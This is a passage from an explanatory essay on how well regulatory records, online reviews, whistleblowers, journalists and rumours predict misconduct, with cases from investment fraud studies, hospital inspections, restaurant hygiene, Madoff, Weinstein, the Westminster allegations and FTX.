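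The same investor would have avoided firms with no known fraud in 2,673 firm-years, about 18 for each firm-year with fraud. Precision is therefore 5.3%, and the likelihood ratio is 5.8, higher than that of the Glassdoor model with employee ratings. Dimmock and Gerken found no evidence that the flagged firms earned higher returns or charged lower fees, so investors lose little by acting on such a weak suspicion, but the wrongly suspected firms would lose clients.

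The typical fraud lasted five and a half years, so most of the 517 firm-years belong to frauds already under way. Dimmock and Gerken also looked separately at the 87 cases in which a firm was about to start a fraud. The model flagged 33 of them (38%), compared with 26% of continuing frauds. It could therefore predict some frauds before they began, an ability that the studies of employees and short sellers mostly could not show. But its predictions were very imprecise, since the 33 correct flags came with the same 2,673 false alarms.

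The model also detected frauds in new cases. When Dimmock and Gerken built it from nine tenths of the firms and tested it on the rest, it flagged 143 frauds on average instead of 150. They kept all the years of a firm together, so a long fraud could not appear in both groups, as it could in the model of Bao and colleagues. From 2008 to 2010, it flagged 10 of 27 frauds, with 518 false alarms.

### Rogue employees and dishonest bosses

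A follow-up by Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) extends the data to 2015 and more than doubles the number of firm-years. A model built on the longer data performs about as well as the original. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, it flags 27.1% of firm-years with fraud, and avoiding those firms would have prevented 28.6% of the losses. The study is also a chapter of Farizo's *Essays on Financial Institutions and Advisors* (2020).

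The follow-up also separates frauds by rogue employees, who get round their firm's controls, from firm-wide frauds, which senior executives commit or at least tolerate. The model flagged 61.8% of the rogue-employee cases, a likelihood ratio of about 12, but only 20.5% of the firm-wide ones, a ratio of about 4.

In Farizo's study, past civil judgments and criminal convictions predicted fraud by rogue employees but not firm-wide fraud. Farizo attributes the difference to who chooses the firm's procedures. A rogue employee has to work within procedures that somebody else chose, and a firm with weak procedures tends to have old violations on file. Dishonest executives can choose procedures that hide what they are doing.

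Firm-wide fraud accounted for 529 of the 639 cases at registered firms, and its average loss was $93.5 million, compared with $11.7 million for fraud by a rogue employee. The official record is least useful for predicting dishonesty by a firm's executives. People who work with those executives might know more about it, but this data includes no test of whether they do.

The researchers also applied the original model to frauds discovered after they had built it. It caught about 20% of the frauds committed between 2007 and 2011, with a false alarm rate slightly under 5%. Some of its early success had come from a single scandal, in which mutual fund companies let favored investors trade after the daily deadline. The SEC had also made the forms easier to obtain after Dimmock and Gerken first circulated their paper. That change may have deterred some of the firms the model would have caught.

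### Advisers who offend again

Records of individuals are more informative than one might expect from the records of firms. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck, a public database run by the industry's self-regulatory body, to follow all 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States at some time between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the database's 23 categories of entries as misconduct, such as regulatory penalties and customer disputes that ended in a payment. They left out pending complaints and those the adviser won.

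In an average year, 0.60% of advisers had a new entry for misconduct. Among those who already had one, the rate was about 3%. That is five times the average, and the ratio was similar when they were compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year. The risk was highest in the year after an offence, at 11%, then fell to about 4% in the fifth year and was still 1.5% in the ninth. Of all offenders, 27% had offended more than once, compared with the 2% or so expected if misconduct were random.

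About 7.3% of advisers had a record. If 3% of them offend each year, offenders with a record make up roughly 0.22% of all advisers, a little over a third of the 0.60% who offend. So close to two thirds of each year's offenders had a clean record beforehand, and 97% of advisers with a record have no further misconduct detected that year.

A record predicts later misconduct well only if a small group does much of the harm. Egan and colleagues compare financial advisers with doctors, who face malpractice claims at a similar rate of roughly 1% a year. More than half of American doctors eventually face a claim, so a single old claim is much weaker evidence about a doctor than an old settlement is about an adviser.

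Employers did act on misconduct. Within a year, 48% of advisers with a new offence left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Advisers were more likely to leave when the payment to the customer was larger. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% of leavers without an offence.

Advisers with misconduct records who changed firms tended to join ones that already employed more offenders and were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. Partly as a result, the share of advisers with a record varies widely between firms. In 2015 it was almost one in five at Oppenheimer & Co. and one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Oppenheimer responded that it had since made significant changes to its management and its ranks of advisers. Anyone could have looked up these records for free, yet the firms with many offenders kept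 finding customers, mostly small investors, who may not have known the records existed.

### Firms without a history

In the follow-up data on investment managers, fraud occurred in 2.3% of firm-years with a past violation on file and in 0.66% of those without one. The rate for clean records was only about a third below the average of 0.98%. Because clean records are so common, more than half of the firm-years with fraud (673 of 1,260) were at firms with no violation on file for themselves or a sister company. For these firms, the model had data only on conflicts of interest and clients, and it flagged just 13.2% of their frauds.

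A new firm's clean record is even weaker evidence of good conduct. An old firm without violations has usually been through several inspections, while a new one may have no violations because nobody has inspected it yet. Dimmock and Gerken's first study found no link between a firm's age and fraud, but in the longer data younger firms, which have the shortest records, were somewhat more likely to commit it, especially firm-wide fraud. Farizo suggests that an established firm has more reputation to lose.

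An outsider can still learn something about a new firm from its structure, which it must disclose on its first form, and from the people who run it. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was 37% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of it. They knew only who ran each firm in 2015, so some of the firms' misconduct may have happened before the owner or executive arrived. A founder who has never worked in a regulated industry has no such record, so former colleagues' opinions may be the only available evidence of the founder's past conduct.

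### When inspectors return to the same firms

Another weakness of records is that regulators help to create them. An agency with few inspectors usually sends them where it has found trouble before. This is sensible, but the extra scrutiny makes past offenders look worse than other firms, as it did with Arthur Andersen's clients.

Suppose a regulator supervises 1,000 firms. Each has a 20% chance of breaking a rule in any year, regardless of its past violations. The regulator can carry out 200 inspections a year, and an inspection always finds a violation if there is one.

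1. In the first year, it picks 200 firms at random and finds violations at 40.
2. In the second year, it inspects those 40 again and picks the other 160 at random from the remaining 960 firms.
3. It finds violations at 8 of the 40 and at 32 of the 160.

The official record now lists new violations at 20% of the firms with a history (8 of 40) and at 3.3% of the others (32 of 960). Past offenders appear six times as likely to offend as the other firms, although all the firms are identical. By the third year, 72 firms have a record and will receive an inspection, which leaves 128 visits for the other 928. In a model trained on these records, past violations would be an excellent predictor, and if the regulator used the model to plan inspections, the next year's data would seem to confirm it.

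Counting violations per inspection removes the error and gives 20% for both groups. Researchers often can't do this because they have records of violations but not of inspections that found no violations.

It is hard to say how much of the evidence from investment managers has this flaw. Dimmock and Gerken acknowledge that past violations make an SEC examination more likely. They argue that if these examinations explained their result, frauds at firms with past violations should have come to light sooner, but they found no link between past violations and how long a fraud lasted. This test is only partly reassuring because it covers only frauds that were eventually detected. In the follow-up, firms that had committed fraud before were less likely to continue a new fraud into another year, as one would expect if regulators were watching them, but this result is only weakly significant.

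This problem should affect the figures for financial advisers less, because about half of the entries came from customers' disputes and only about one in six from a regulator's action. Customers might be quicker to complain about an adviser with a record, but many seem not to check advisers' records, and closer attention would have to last nine years to explain the whole pattern.

### Hospital risk scores and patients' comments

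Inspections of English hospitals provide a fairer test because they also covered hospitals with good reputations. In 2013 the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates the hospitals, began a new series of inspections and promised to visit every National Health Service hospital trust (an administrative group of one or more hospitals) by July 2016, however risky it seemed. Large teams of specialists rated each trust as outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate. These ratings are only a rough measure of misconduct, since poor care is not always misconduct.

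At the same time, the CQC was using a system called Intelligent Monitoring to calculate a risk score for every trust. The score combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and the CQC divided the total by the highest possible total. A trust with 21 points out of 300 would score 7%, just enough for the highest of six risk bands. All indicators had the same weight, whether they concerned deaths or flu vaccinations for staff.

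*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of the next 103 inspections. It used the original scores because the CQC moved any trust that it had placed in "special measures" to the top risk band, regardless of its score. The adjusted bands would have made the system look more accurate than it was, because they reflected what the CQC already knew about those trusts.

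The scores were poor predictors of which trusts inspectors would judge inadequate or in need of improvement. Inspectors gave one of these ratings to 39 of the 50 trusts in the three higher risk bands (78%) and 43 of the 53 in the lower bands (81%). The score's AUC for this task was 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. It was slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. The highest risk band contained 27 of the 103 trusts and 6 of the 13 judged inadequate, but chance could explain this result.

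Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, then tested public comments. They collected about 76,000 reviews from NHS Choices, a government website, and 69,000 from Facebook, all with ratings from one to five stars. They also collected 1.3 million Twitter posts, found that only about 21,000 were feedback on care, and trained a model to give those a star rating. For each hospital or trust, they averaged all the ratings from the 90 days before an inspection.

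If the CQC had inspected only the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages, it would have found 70 of them (87.5%) inadequate or in need of improvement, compared with 72% if it had picked hospitals at random. None of the six outstanding hospitals was among the 80.

The published counts allow a direct comparison with the risk score. In this table, "poor" means either of the two lower ratings. In the first three rows, the trusts flagged by the risk score are those in its top three bands, and in the last three rows, only those in its top band. Those flagged by patients' comments are the 50 trusts or 80 hospitals with the lowest averages.

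| | Risk score, 103 trust inspections | Comments, 196 trust inspections | Comments, 262 hospital inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, poor | 48% | 31% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate, poor | 52% | 12% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio, poor | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Hit rate, inadequate | 46% | 41% | 47% |
| False-alarm rate, inadequate | 23% | 24% | 28% |
| Likelihood ratio, inadequate | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

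Patients' comments were clearly better at separating poor hospitals from good ones, but they did no better than the failed risk score at finding the inadequate hospitals, which matter most to a regulator. They missed 16 of 30. The risk score's slight advantage in the last row means nothing, because the samples differ and include few inadequate trusts.

Griffiths and Leaver noticed that patients were better at recognising good hospitals than bad ones. They suggest that the worst hospitals may have had problems that patients could not see. Most patients have no medical training, and their comments are probably informative because the poor management that causes rude staff and late appointments also affects treatment. Inspectors may also have paid a lot of attention to patient satisfaction, in which case the comments partly predicted what the inspectors valued.

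Small organisations can have too few comments to be useful, just as new ones can have too few records. Griffiths and Leaver had to drop 87 of 543 ratings because the hospital or trust had fewer than ten recent comments.

Official data may still be useful, even though this risk score failed. The CQC gave equal weight to 150 indicators without checking which of them predicted anything, whereas Dimmock and Gerken estimated their weights from known frauds. Before replacing the score, the CQC studied which indicators were most strongly related to its ratings, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*. Griffiths and colleagues had proposed a similar exercise, and added that if no model worked, the CQC might do better to inspect trusts in rotation or at random. There was little to gain from choosing trusts carefully, because 82 of the 103 inspections ended in one of the two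 lower ratings.

### Restaurant reviews and hygiene

Restaurant hygiene is closer to misconduct, because inspectors record breaches of specific rules. In 2013 Jun Seok Kang and colleagues reported that they could use the text of Yelp reviews to distinguish Seattle restaurants with severe violations from those with none, with more than 82% accuracy. Some people hoped cities could use reviews to decide where to send inspectors.

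Six years later, Altenburger and Ho, in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, traced much of this success to the choice of cases. The original study had used only 612 of roughly 13,000 inspections, from restaurants with extremely good or extremely bad results. When Altenburger and Ho used all the inspections, a restaurant's inspection history predicted its next result better than its reviews did, and adding reviews to the history did not significantly improve the prediction.

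The selection matters because precision falls when violations are rare. If 2% of inspections found severe violations, and a model correctly classified 82% of both good and bad restaurants, fewer than one in ten of the restaurants it flagged would have severe violations. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the model classifies mediocre restaurants as accurately as spotless ones, and the original test left out mediocre restaurants.

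Reviews were more useful in studies of New York, within limits. Lab Manager's *Customer Reviews and Health Inspections Drive Consistent Good Hygiene at Restaurants* describes research on inspections from 2010 to 2016. In that research, reviews helped identify restaurants that let their hygiene slip after passing an inspection, which an inspection record cannot show until the next visit.

The most recent test, by Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas, explains some of the disagreement. They analyzed millions of Yelp reviews and found that a review's value depends on the type of violation, according to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026). Reviews contained useful information about pests, spoiled food and food served at the wrong temperature, which diners notice, but revealed little about the less visible problems that inspectors also check. Glassdoor reviews had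 the same limitation and worked best for offences that employees experience themselves.

The working paper behind that study, *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, also reports that diners avoid restaurants whose reviews mention such problems. There is some evidence that restaurants with more exposure to Yelp are cleaner in ways that diners can judge. If a review prompts a restaurant to clean up before an inspection, the review will look like a false alarm.

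Comments about hygiene are also rare. For *Assessing restaurant consumers food safety comments on social media*, Arendt, Kim and Coleman (2025) collected 273,615 Yelp reviews of New York restaurants, but found only 276 about food safety in their three-month study period. Such comments will hardly affect a restaurant's average rating, so someone has to search the reviews for them.

New York's health department searched Yelp reviews for signs of food poisoning in a nine-month pilot with computer scientists from Columbia University. According to The Counter's *Is Yelp the next diagnostic tool for foodborne illness?*, they found 468 reviews that described something like food poisoning, and customers had reported only 3% of these cases to the city. Officials wrote to the reviewers, interviewed some by telephone and discovered three outbreaks they had not known about, a tenth of all restaurant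 outbreaks in that period.

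## Whistleblowers, journalists and whisper networks

False accounts, bribes and sexual assaults are harder for outsiders to spot than mice in a restaurant, and they usually come out only if someone with inside knowledge tells a regulator, a reporter or a friend.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept only those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and discarded cases that a judge had dismissed or the company had settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. The person who became famous for exposing a fraud was not always the first to do so. For Enron, they credit the Texas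 edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

In 64 cases the company itself disclosed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
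| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. Only five exposed a fraud openly. The researchers credited short sellers with exposing another 17 because short selling had jumped just before the news, which suggested that a short seller had leaked it.

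Employees revealed more frauds than any other group in the table, but their 26 cases are only 12% of the full 216. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If they are right, employees knew about the fraud in most of these cases, but someone else revealed it first. The researchers could not rule out that some employees had secretly tipped off journalists.

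Employees had good reasons to keep quiet about fraud. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many others stayed anonymous (the paper gives their share as 37% in one place and 45% in another). The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed false accounting at Xerox, said his client would never get another job in corporate America. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in other ways. By contrast, none of the 17 journalists whose careers the researchers followed moved to a worse job within a year, while 12% of their colleagues in similar positions did.

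The big exception for employees is fraud against the American government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports such fraud can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that came out through external channels, compared with 14% in other industries.

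The share of shareholder lawsuits that judges dismissed or companies settled for small sums was lower in healthcare, where such rewards are available, than in other industries. This suggests that paying informants need not ruin the quality of their tips by attracting false accusations, though the evidence is indirect because it counts weak lawsuits rather than weak tips.

People who told the truth often had mixed motives. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against the shares, and offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He earned only a small consulting contract. An outsider who dismissed every accuser who had a grudge or a financial interest would have missed several of these frauds.

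Since speaking up costs so much, silence from a company's staff is weak evidence that the company is honest.

### How often the press gets there first

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, distinguished journalists who investigate from those who repeat what analysts, auditors or lawsuits have already alleged. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), he searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier reports of 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had confirmed between 1987 and 2002. In 75 cases (29%), a journalist had published the allegation before the company or the SEC announced anything.

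Most of these journalists were passing on other people's findings. Original reporting accounted for just over 10% of the 263 cases, close to the 9% of frauds (20 of 216) that Dyck and colleagues credited to the media. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a journalist published something new, and hardly moved when the article repeated existing allegations. Ten articles about the same lawsuit therefore count as only one source against a company.

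Five of the 75 stories came from Herb Greenberg of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. In the mid-1990s he noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices that gave only a telephone number. He rang it and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while publicly reporting strong results. He found this story without an informant, by following up a public advertisement that others had ignored.

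These figures may overrate the press, because journalists influence which frauds are recorded. An SEC official once estimated that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. Press coverage also seems to have affected lawsuits over backdated stock options. Companies had falsely dated executives' options to earlier days when the share price was low, which made the options more valuable. The probability that a company did this can be estimated from the statistical pattern of its grants. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) compares companies named by the *Wall Street Journal* with unnamed companies that were about as likely to have backdated. Shareholders were less likely to sue the unnamed companies. A study that used lawsuits to identify guilty companies would therefore have overrated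 the newspaper's judgment.

Neither Miller nor Dyck and colleagues counted the articles that accused an honest company. *Columbia Journalism Review* complained about this gap in Miller's study, because nobody can judge how accurate press accusations are from the correct ones alone.

### Why a firm with many complaints may be the better one

Many companies run hotlines on which staff can report misconduct anonymously to management. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch use hotline data from more than 900 listed companies to show that those whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less money paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9%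 and 20.4%.

In a hypothetical example, staff at one firm notice 100 problems in a year and report 60. Staff at another notice 200 but report only 40 because they expect nothing good to come of reporting. The second firm has twice as many problems but a third fewer complaints, and its managers know about only a fifth of its problems.

Stubben and Welch think that the reports let managers deal with problems before they end in court. But the figures would look much the same if well-run companies both encouraged reporting and gave people fewer reasons to sue. Consistent with this, companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, as did companies whose profits depended more on accounting judgments, which can be a sign of manipulation. On either explanation, a raw count of complaints is a poor measure of misconduct. Gossip can mislead in the same way, because people may criticise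 an open organisation freely but say nothing about one where they are afraid to speak.

Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand hotline reports, in which people pass on what a colleague told them, than firsthand ones. Stubben and Welch found this in more than two million reports filed between 2004 and 2017 (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They suggest that people submit petty complaints about their own treatment but rarely do so for somebody else. People with firsthand knowledge of something serious may also be afraid to report it because they took part.

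"Substantiated" here means that management accepted the report, not necessarily that it was true. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) describes later experiments in which managers suspected firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest and assumed that people pass along only legitimate concerns. Part of the 47.7% may therefore reflect what managers are inclined to believe. Still, companies with more secondhand reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, which suggests that the reports were not mostly noise.

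### How often published rumours come true

Researchers can rarely count how many rumours in a business are true, because most leave no record and many never reach a clear outcome. Merger rumours are an exception, because everyone can see whether somebody bids for the company.

In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura traced 501 merger rumours that newspapers published between 2000 and 2011 back to the first article that reported each one. The company received a public bid within a year in 167 cases, a precision of 33%. Some of the other rumours may have been true when published, if talks took place and then failed.

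That is far better than chance, although two rumours in three came to nothing. If one in 20 of these companies would have received a bid in any given year (a made-up figure), the odds of a bid without a rumour would be 1:19. With a rumour, they were 167:334, or 1:2, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9.5.

The accurate rumours were more likely to include specifics, such as a price, a list of possible bidders or a report that talks were under way. Vague words such as "maybe", "appears" and "conceivable" were more common in rumours that didn't come true. Older journalists, those with a degree in journalism and those who specialised in the company's industry were more accurate. The odds that a rumour came true were about six times as high if the reporter was Dennis Berman. Whether the source was anonymous made no difference.

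Rumours about famous companies were less reliable. The odds that a bid followed were 1.65 times as high when the company did not own one of the world's most valuable brands. In 1993, before the study period, the *Seattle Times* filled its front page with speculation that General Electric might buy Boeing, the city's best-known employer. A reader wrote that the newspaper box outside his workplace had sold out for the first time he could remember. General Electric never made a bid. People enjoy talking about famous companies, so rumours about them can spread without much evidence.

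Rumours that more newspapers covered were more likely to be true. But Susan Shu and her colleagues counted Twitter posts about merger rumours and found that heavily tweeted ones were no more likely to come true, Boston College reports. Newspapers may make some effort to check a rumour before repeating it, while Twitter users can repeat one just because they find it interesting. The difference fits the cascade models, in which repetition alone adds no information.

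Rumours of misconduct would appear less accurate than merger rumours even if they were true just as often. If a third of accusations are true but only about one fraud in three comes to light, only about one accusation in nine will ever be confirmed. Ahern and Sosyura's figure also covers only rumours that newspapers chose to print. They note that one of their checks would ideally use all rumours, published and unpublished, with their outcomes, but nobody has such a list.

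### What people suspected about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff was a respected New York stockbroker who also managed money for thousands of clients. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with money from new ones and inventing the trades on their statements. He confessed in December 2008, pleaded guilty in March 2009 and was sentenced to 150 years in prison. Afterwards, many people in finance said they had long doubted him, and in his case there are documents that can be used to test that claim.

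The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had not stopped Madoff. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that he found the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992, and that none of its three examinations and two investigations was thorough or competent.

| When | Who raised doubts | What they noticed | What the SEC did |
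|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Customers of a firm that sent its money to Madoff | Suspiciously safe, steady returns | Acted against that firm but did not verify Madoff's trading |
| 2000–2001 | Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm | Returns that the stated strategy could not produce | Declined to investigate |
| 2001 | Two financial publications, *MARHedge* and *Barron's* | Steady returns that others in the business could not explain | Did not follow up |
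| 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Signs that Madoff might not be trading at all | Began an examination and left it unresolved |
| 2003–2004 | Staff of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, in internal e-mails | A strategy they could not make sense of | Found the e-mails in 2004, examined Madoff in 2005 and missed the fraud |
| 2005 | Markopolos again | A probable Ponzi scheme | Opened an investigation and later closed it |

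These warnings were less independent than they appear in the table. In a 2001 e-mail that the SEC later released, Markopolos told the agency that journalists at *MARHedge* were working from his materials. The reporter also interviewed traders and fund managers who had their own doubts, so the article did more than repeat his claims. But an SEC official who received both the complaint and the article would have been wrong to count them as two separate discoveries.

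Renaissance had money with Madoff through another fund. Newsday reports that Nat Simons, who managed the fund involved, couldn't work out Madoff's strategy and worried about what might happen. In another e-mail from the SEC exhibits, an employee of an investment firm reported that a former Madoff trader had said in a job interview that Madoff picked the best trades for his hedge fund. A consultant had heard a similar story from another former trader, and the head of the consultancy had said in confidence that he expected Madoff to run into serious trouble.

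These people were right to distrust Madoff but wrong about what he was doing. They thought he was giving his fund the best trades, when the fund's trades were fictitious. The mistake mattered because the fund's investors would have profited from the rumored misconduct. Such a mistake can also misdirect investigators. SEC examiners spent much of their effort on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his brokerage customers, which he was not doing.

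The SEC's examiners never obtained independent records of Bernard Madoff's trades. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how consultants repeated parts of the examinations and compared the trades on a client fund's statements for a few days in March 2005 with the records of the organisations that settle share trades. The consultants concluded that this comparison would have exposed a serious discrepancy and, with further inquiry, would probably have uncovered the fraud.

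Part of the problem was the accuser's standing. After Markopolos sent his 2005 report, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", one investigator wrote to a colleague about having "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009). Dyck and colleagues found that half of the analysts who exposed a fraud already had a place in the profession's star rankings, compared with one in ten of the other analysts covering the same companies. People may listen more readily to accusers with high standing, whatever the quality of their evidence.

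The SEC's inspector general found no evidence that assistant director Eric Swanson's romantic relationship with Madoff's niece, or any financial tie, had influenced the agency's examinations of Madoff. The relationship had raised suspicions that friends inside the agency had protected him. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) instead attributes the failure to systematic breakdowns in how the agency worked.

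### Harvey Weinstein and the list of media men

A *whisper network* is a private chain of warnings between people who trust each other. The best-known examples concern sexual misconduct, whose victims often fear for their careers and may have signed agreements not to talk.

Stories about the film producer Harvey Weinstein had circulated in Hollywood for years. When Seth MacFarlane announced the Oscar nominations for best supporting actress in 2013, he joked that the five women no longer had to pretend to find Weinstein attractive, and the audience laughed. In October 2017 Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey reported in the *New York Times* that Weinstein had reached settlements with at least eight women. Days later Ronan Farrow published accusations by 13 women in the *New Yorker*. Sixteen current and former executives and assistants told Farrow they had witnessed or knew of unwanted advances, and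 all sixteen said Weinstein's behavior was widely known at his companies.

What "everyone knew" about Harvey Weinstein varied a great deal. Some had heard of particular assaults or settlements, while others knew only that he was a bully who chased actresses. The director Quentin Tarantino, who had worked with Weinstein for decades, told the *New York Times* that he had known enough to do more than he did. The warnings did not reach everyone who needed them, since a young actress new to the business had no friends in it to pass them on.

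Courts later established part of what the women said. A New York jury convicted Weinstein of rape and another sexual offence in 2020, and a Los Angeles jury convicted him of rape in 2022. In 2024 New York's highest court overturned the first verdict because the trial judge had let women testify about alleged assaults that were not among the charges. At the retrial in 2025, the jury convicted him of one sexual assault and acquitted him of another, and the judge declared a mistrial on a rape charge. Weinstein has always denied having sex with anyone without consent.

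The 2024 ruling concerns a problem that also affects anyone who relies on reputation. Courts restrict evidence of a defendant's other bad acts because jurors may convict him for his character, without enough proof of the crime in question, but no such rule restricts gossip.

The week after the first Weinstein article, the writer Moira Donegan set up an online spreadsheet called "Shitty Media Men", where women could anonymously warn each other about men in American journalism and publishing. She took it down after about 12 hours, but by then it had spread far beyond its intended readers and named about 70 men. The accusations ranged from unpleasant messages to rape. A note at the top warned readers that the entries were allegations and rumours, and Donegan later acknowledged that the format was open to false accusations.

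Some of the entries led employers to open inquiries, and several men lost their jobs or resigned. The editor of *The Paris Review*, for example, stepped down during an inquiry by its board and apologised for his behavior towards colleagues and contributors. Other men denied everything, and many entries were never publicly investigated.

One of those who denied the accusations, the writer Stephen Elliott, sued Donegan for defamation in 2018. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled in 2023, reportedly for a six-figure sum. There was no trial, so no court decided whether the accusations against him were true. The settlement is poor evidence either way, because people also settle to avoid the cost of continuing a lawsuit.

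The precision of the list is therefore unknown. Its design also made it hard to judge how much support an accusation had. Donegan marked the names of men whom more than one woman had accused of physical sexual violence. But the contributors were anonymous and could read what others had written, so readers couldn't tell whether two accusations came from separate experiences or from the same story.

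### A suspicion that an inquiry rejected

For decades, people in British politics and journalism passed on stories of a paedophile ring among powerful men at Westminster. In 2012 the MP Tom Watson told Parliament that such a ring might exist. Two years later a man named Carl Beech told the police that politicians, generals and intelligence chiefs had abused him as a child and murdered three boys. A senior detective publicly called his account "credible and true".

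The police closed their investigation in 2016 without charging anyone. Beech had made up the allegations, and in 2019 a jury convicted him of perverting the course of justice. In 2020 the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, which had taken evidence from politicians, officials, police and the security services, reported finding no evidence of an organised Westminster network.

The same inquiry found that some of the rumours about individual politicians had deserved more attention. Senior figures had known of or heard allegations against the MPs Cyril Smith and Peter Morrison, and had done little about them. So the gossip contained some real warnings about particular men, which people had combined over the years into a conspiracy that did not exist. In 2014, nobody could have correctly said whether "the Westminster rumours" were true without considering them separately.

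### Why scandals cannot supply a false-alarm rate

Madoff and Weinstein are famous because they were guilty, so collecting such scandals and asking who had suspected something can at best show how often insiders suspected real offenders (the hit rate). Measuring how often they suspect the innocent (the false-alarm rate) requires knowing what insiders thought of organisations that did nothing wrong.

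Even the hit rate tends to be overestimated, because people search for warnings after a scandal and find them. The inspector general published investors' doubts about Madoff because he turned out to be a criminal. Fund managers presumably write sceptical e-mails about honest rivals too, but nobody has a reason to publish those. The SEC was then receiving hundreds of thousands of tips and complaints a year, and the six about Madoff look obvious now partly because people know to look for them. Writers choosing examples also pass over frauds that surprised insiders, because those make duller stories.

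Studies that start from accusations, as with the media list, have a different limitation: they cover only people or firms with a bad reputation. Investigating every entry could establish precision, the share of those named who were guilty, but would miss offenders whom nobody named. The Westminster case shows that false alarms happen, but a single example cannot show how often.

A fair sample would start with a list of organisations, fixed before anyone knows which of them will get into trouble. Researchers would ask a set of insiders the same question about every organisation, including those that nobody gossips about, and would record the date and accept "no opinion" as an answer. They would interview each person separately and ask whether the opinion came from experience or from somebody else. They would also define misconduct and set a deadline in advance. They would then investigate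 trusted and distrusted organisations equally thoroughly, or at least a random selection of each.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers follow 200 firms, of which 10% commit fraud, and insiders had distrusted 60% of the offenders. If all 20 frauds are exposed, the 95% margin of error on that 60% is about 21 percentage points either way. If only a third are exposed, the researchers have about seven cases and the margin grows to about 36 points. They would need about 92 exposed frauds, and therefore close to 2,800 firms, to reduce the margin to 10 points.

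A cheaper method is to work backwards from old records. Researchers could match each organisation that had a scandal with several similar ones that did not. They would then search the same e-mails, forums or reviews for doubts about all of them, with equal effort and without knowing which were guilty. The Glassdoor studies come close to this because the reviews covered both honest and dishonest firms. Whisper networks rarely leave such records, though in a few cases, such as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, some people wrote down their warnings beforehand.

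## FTX, where warnings and forecasts were written down beforehand

FTX was an online exchange where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm called Alameda Research, and he secretly let Alameda spend money that FTX's customers had deposited. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and both companies went bankrupt with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

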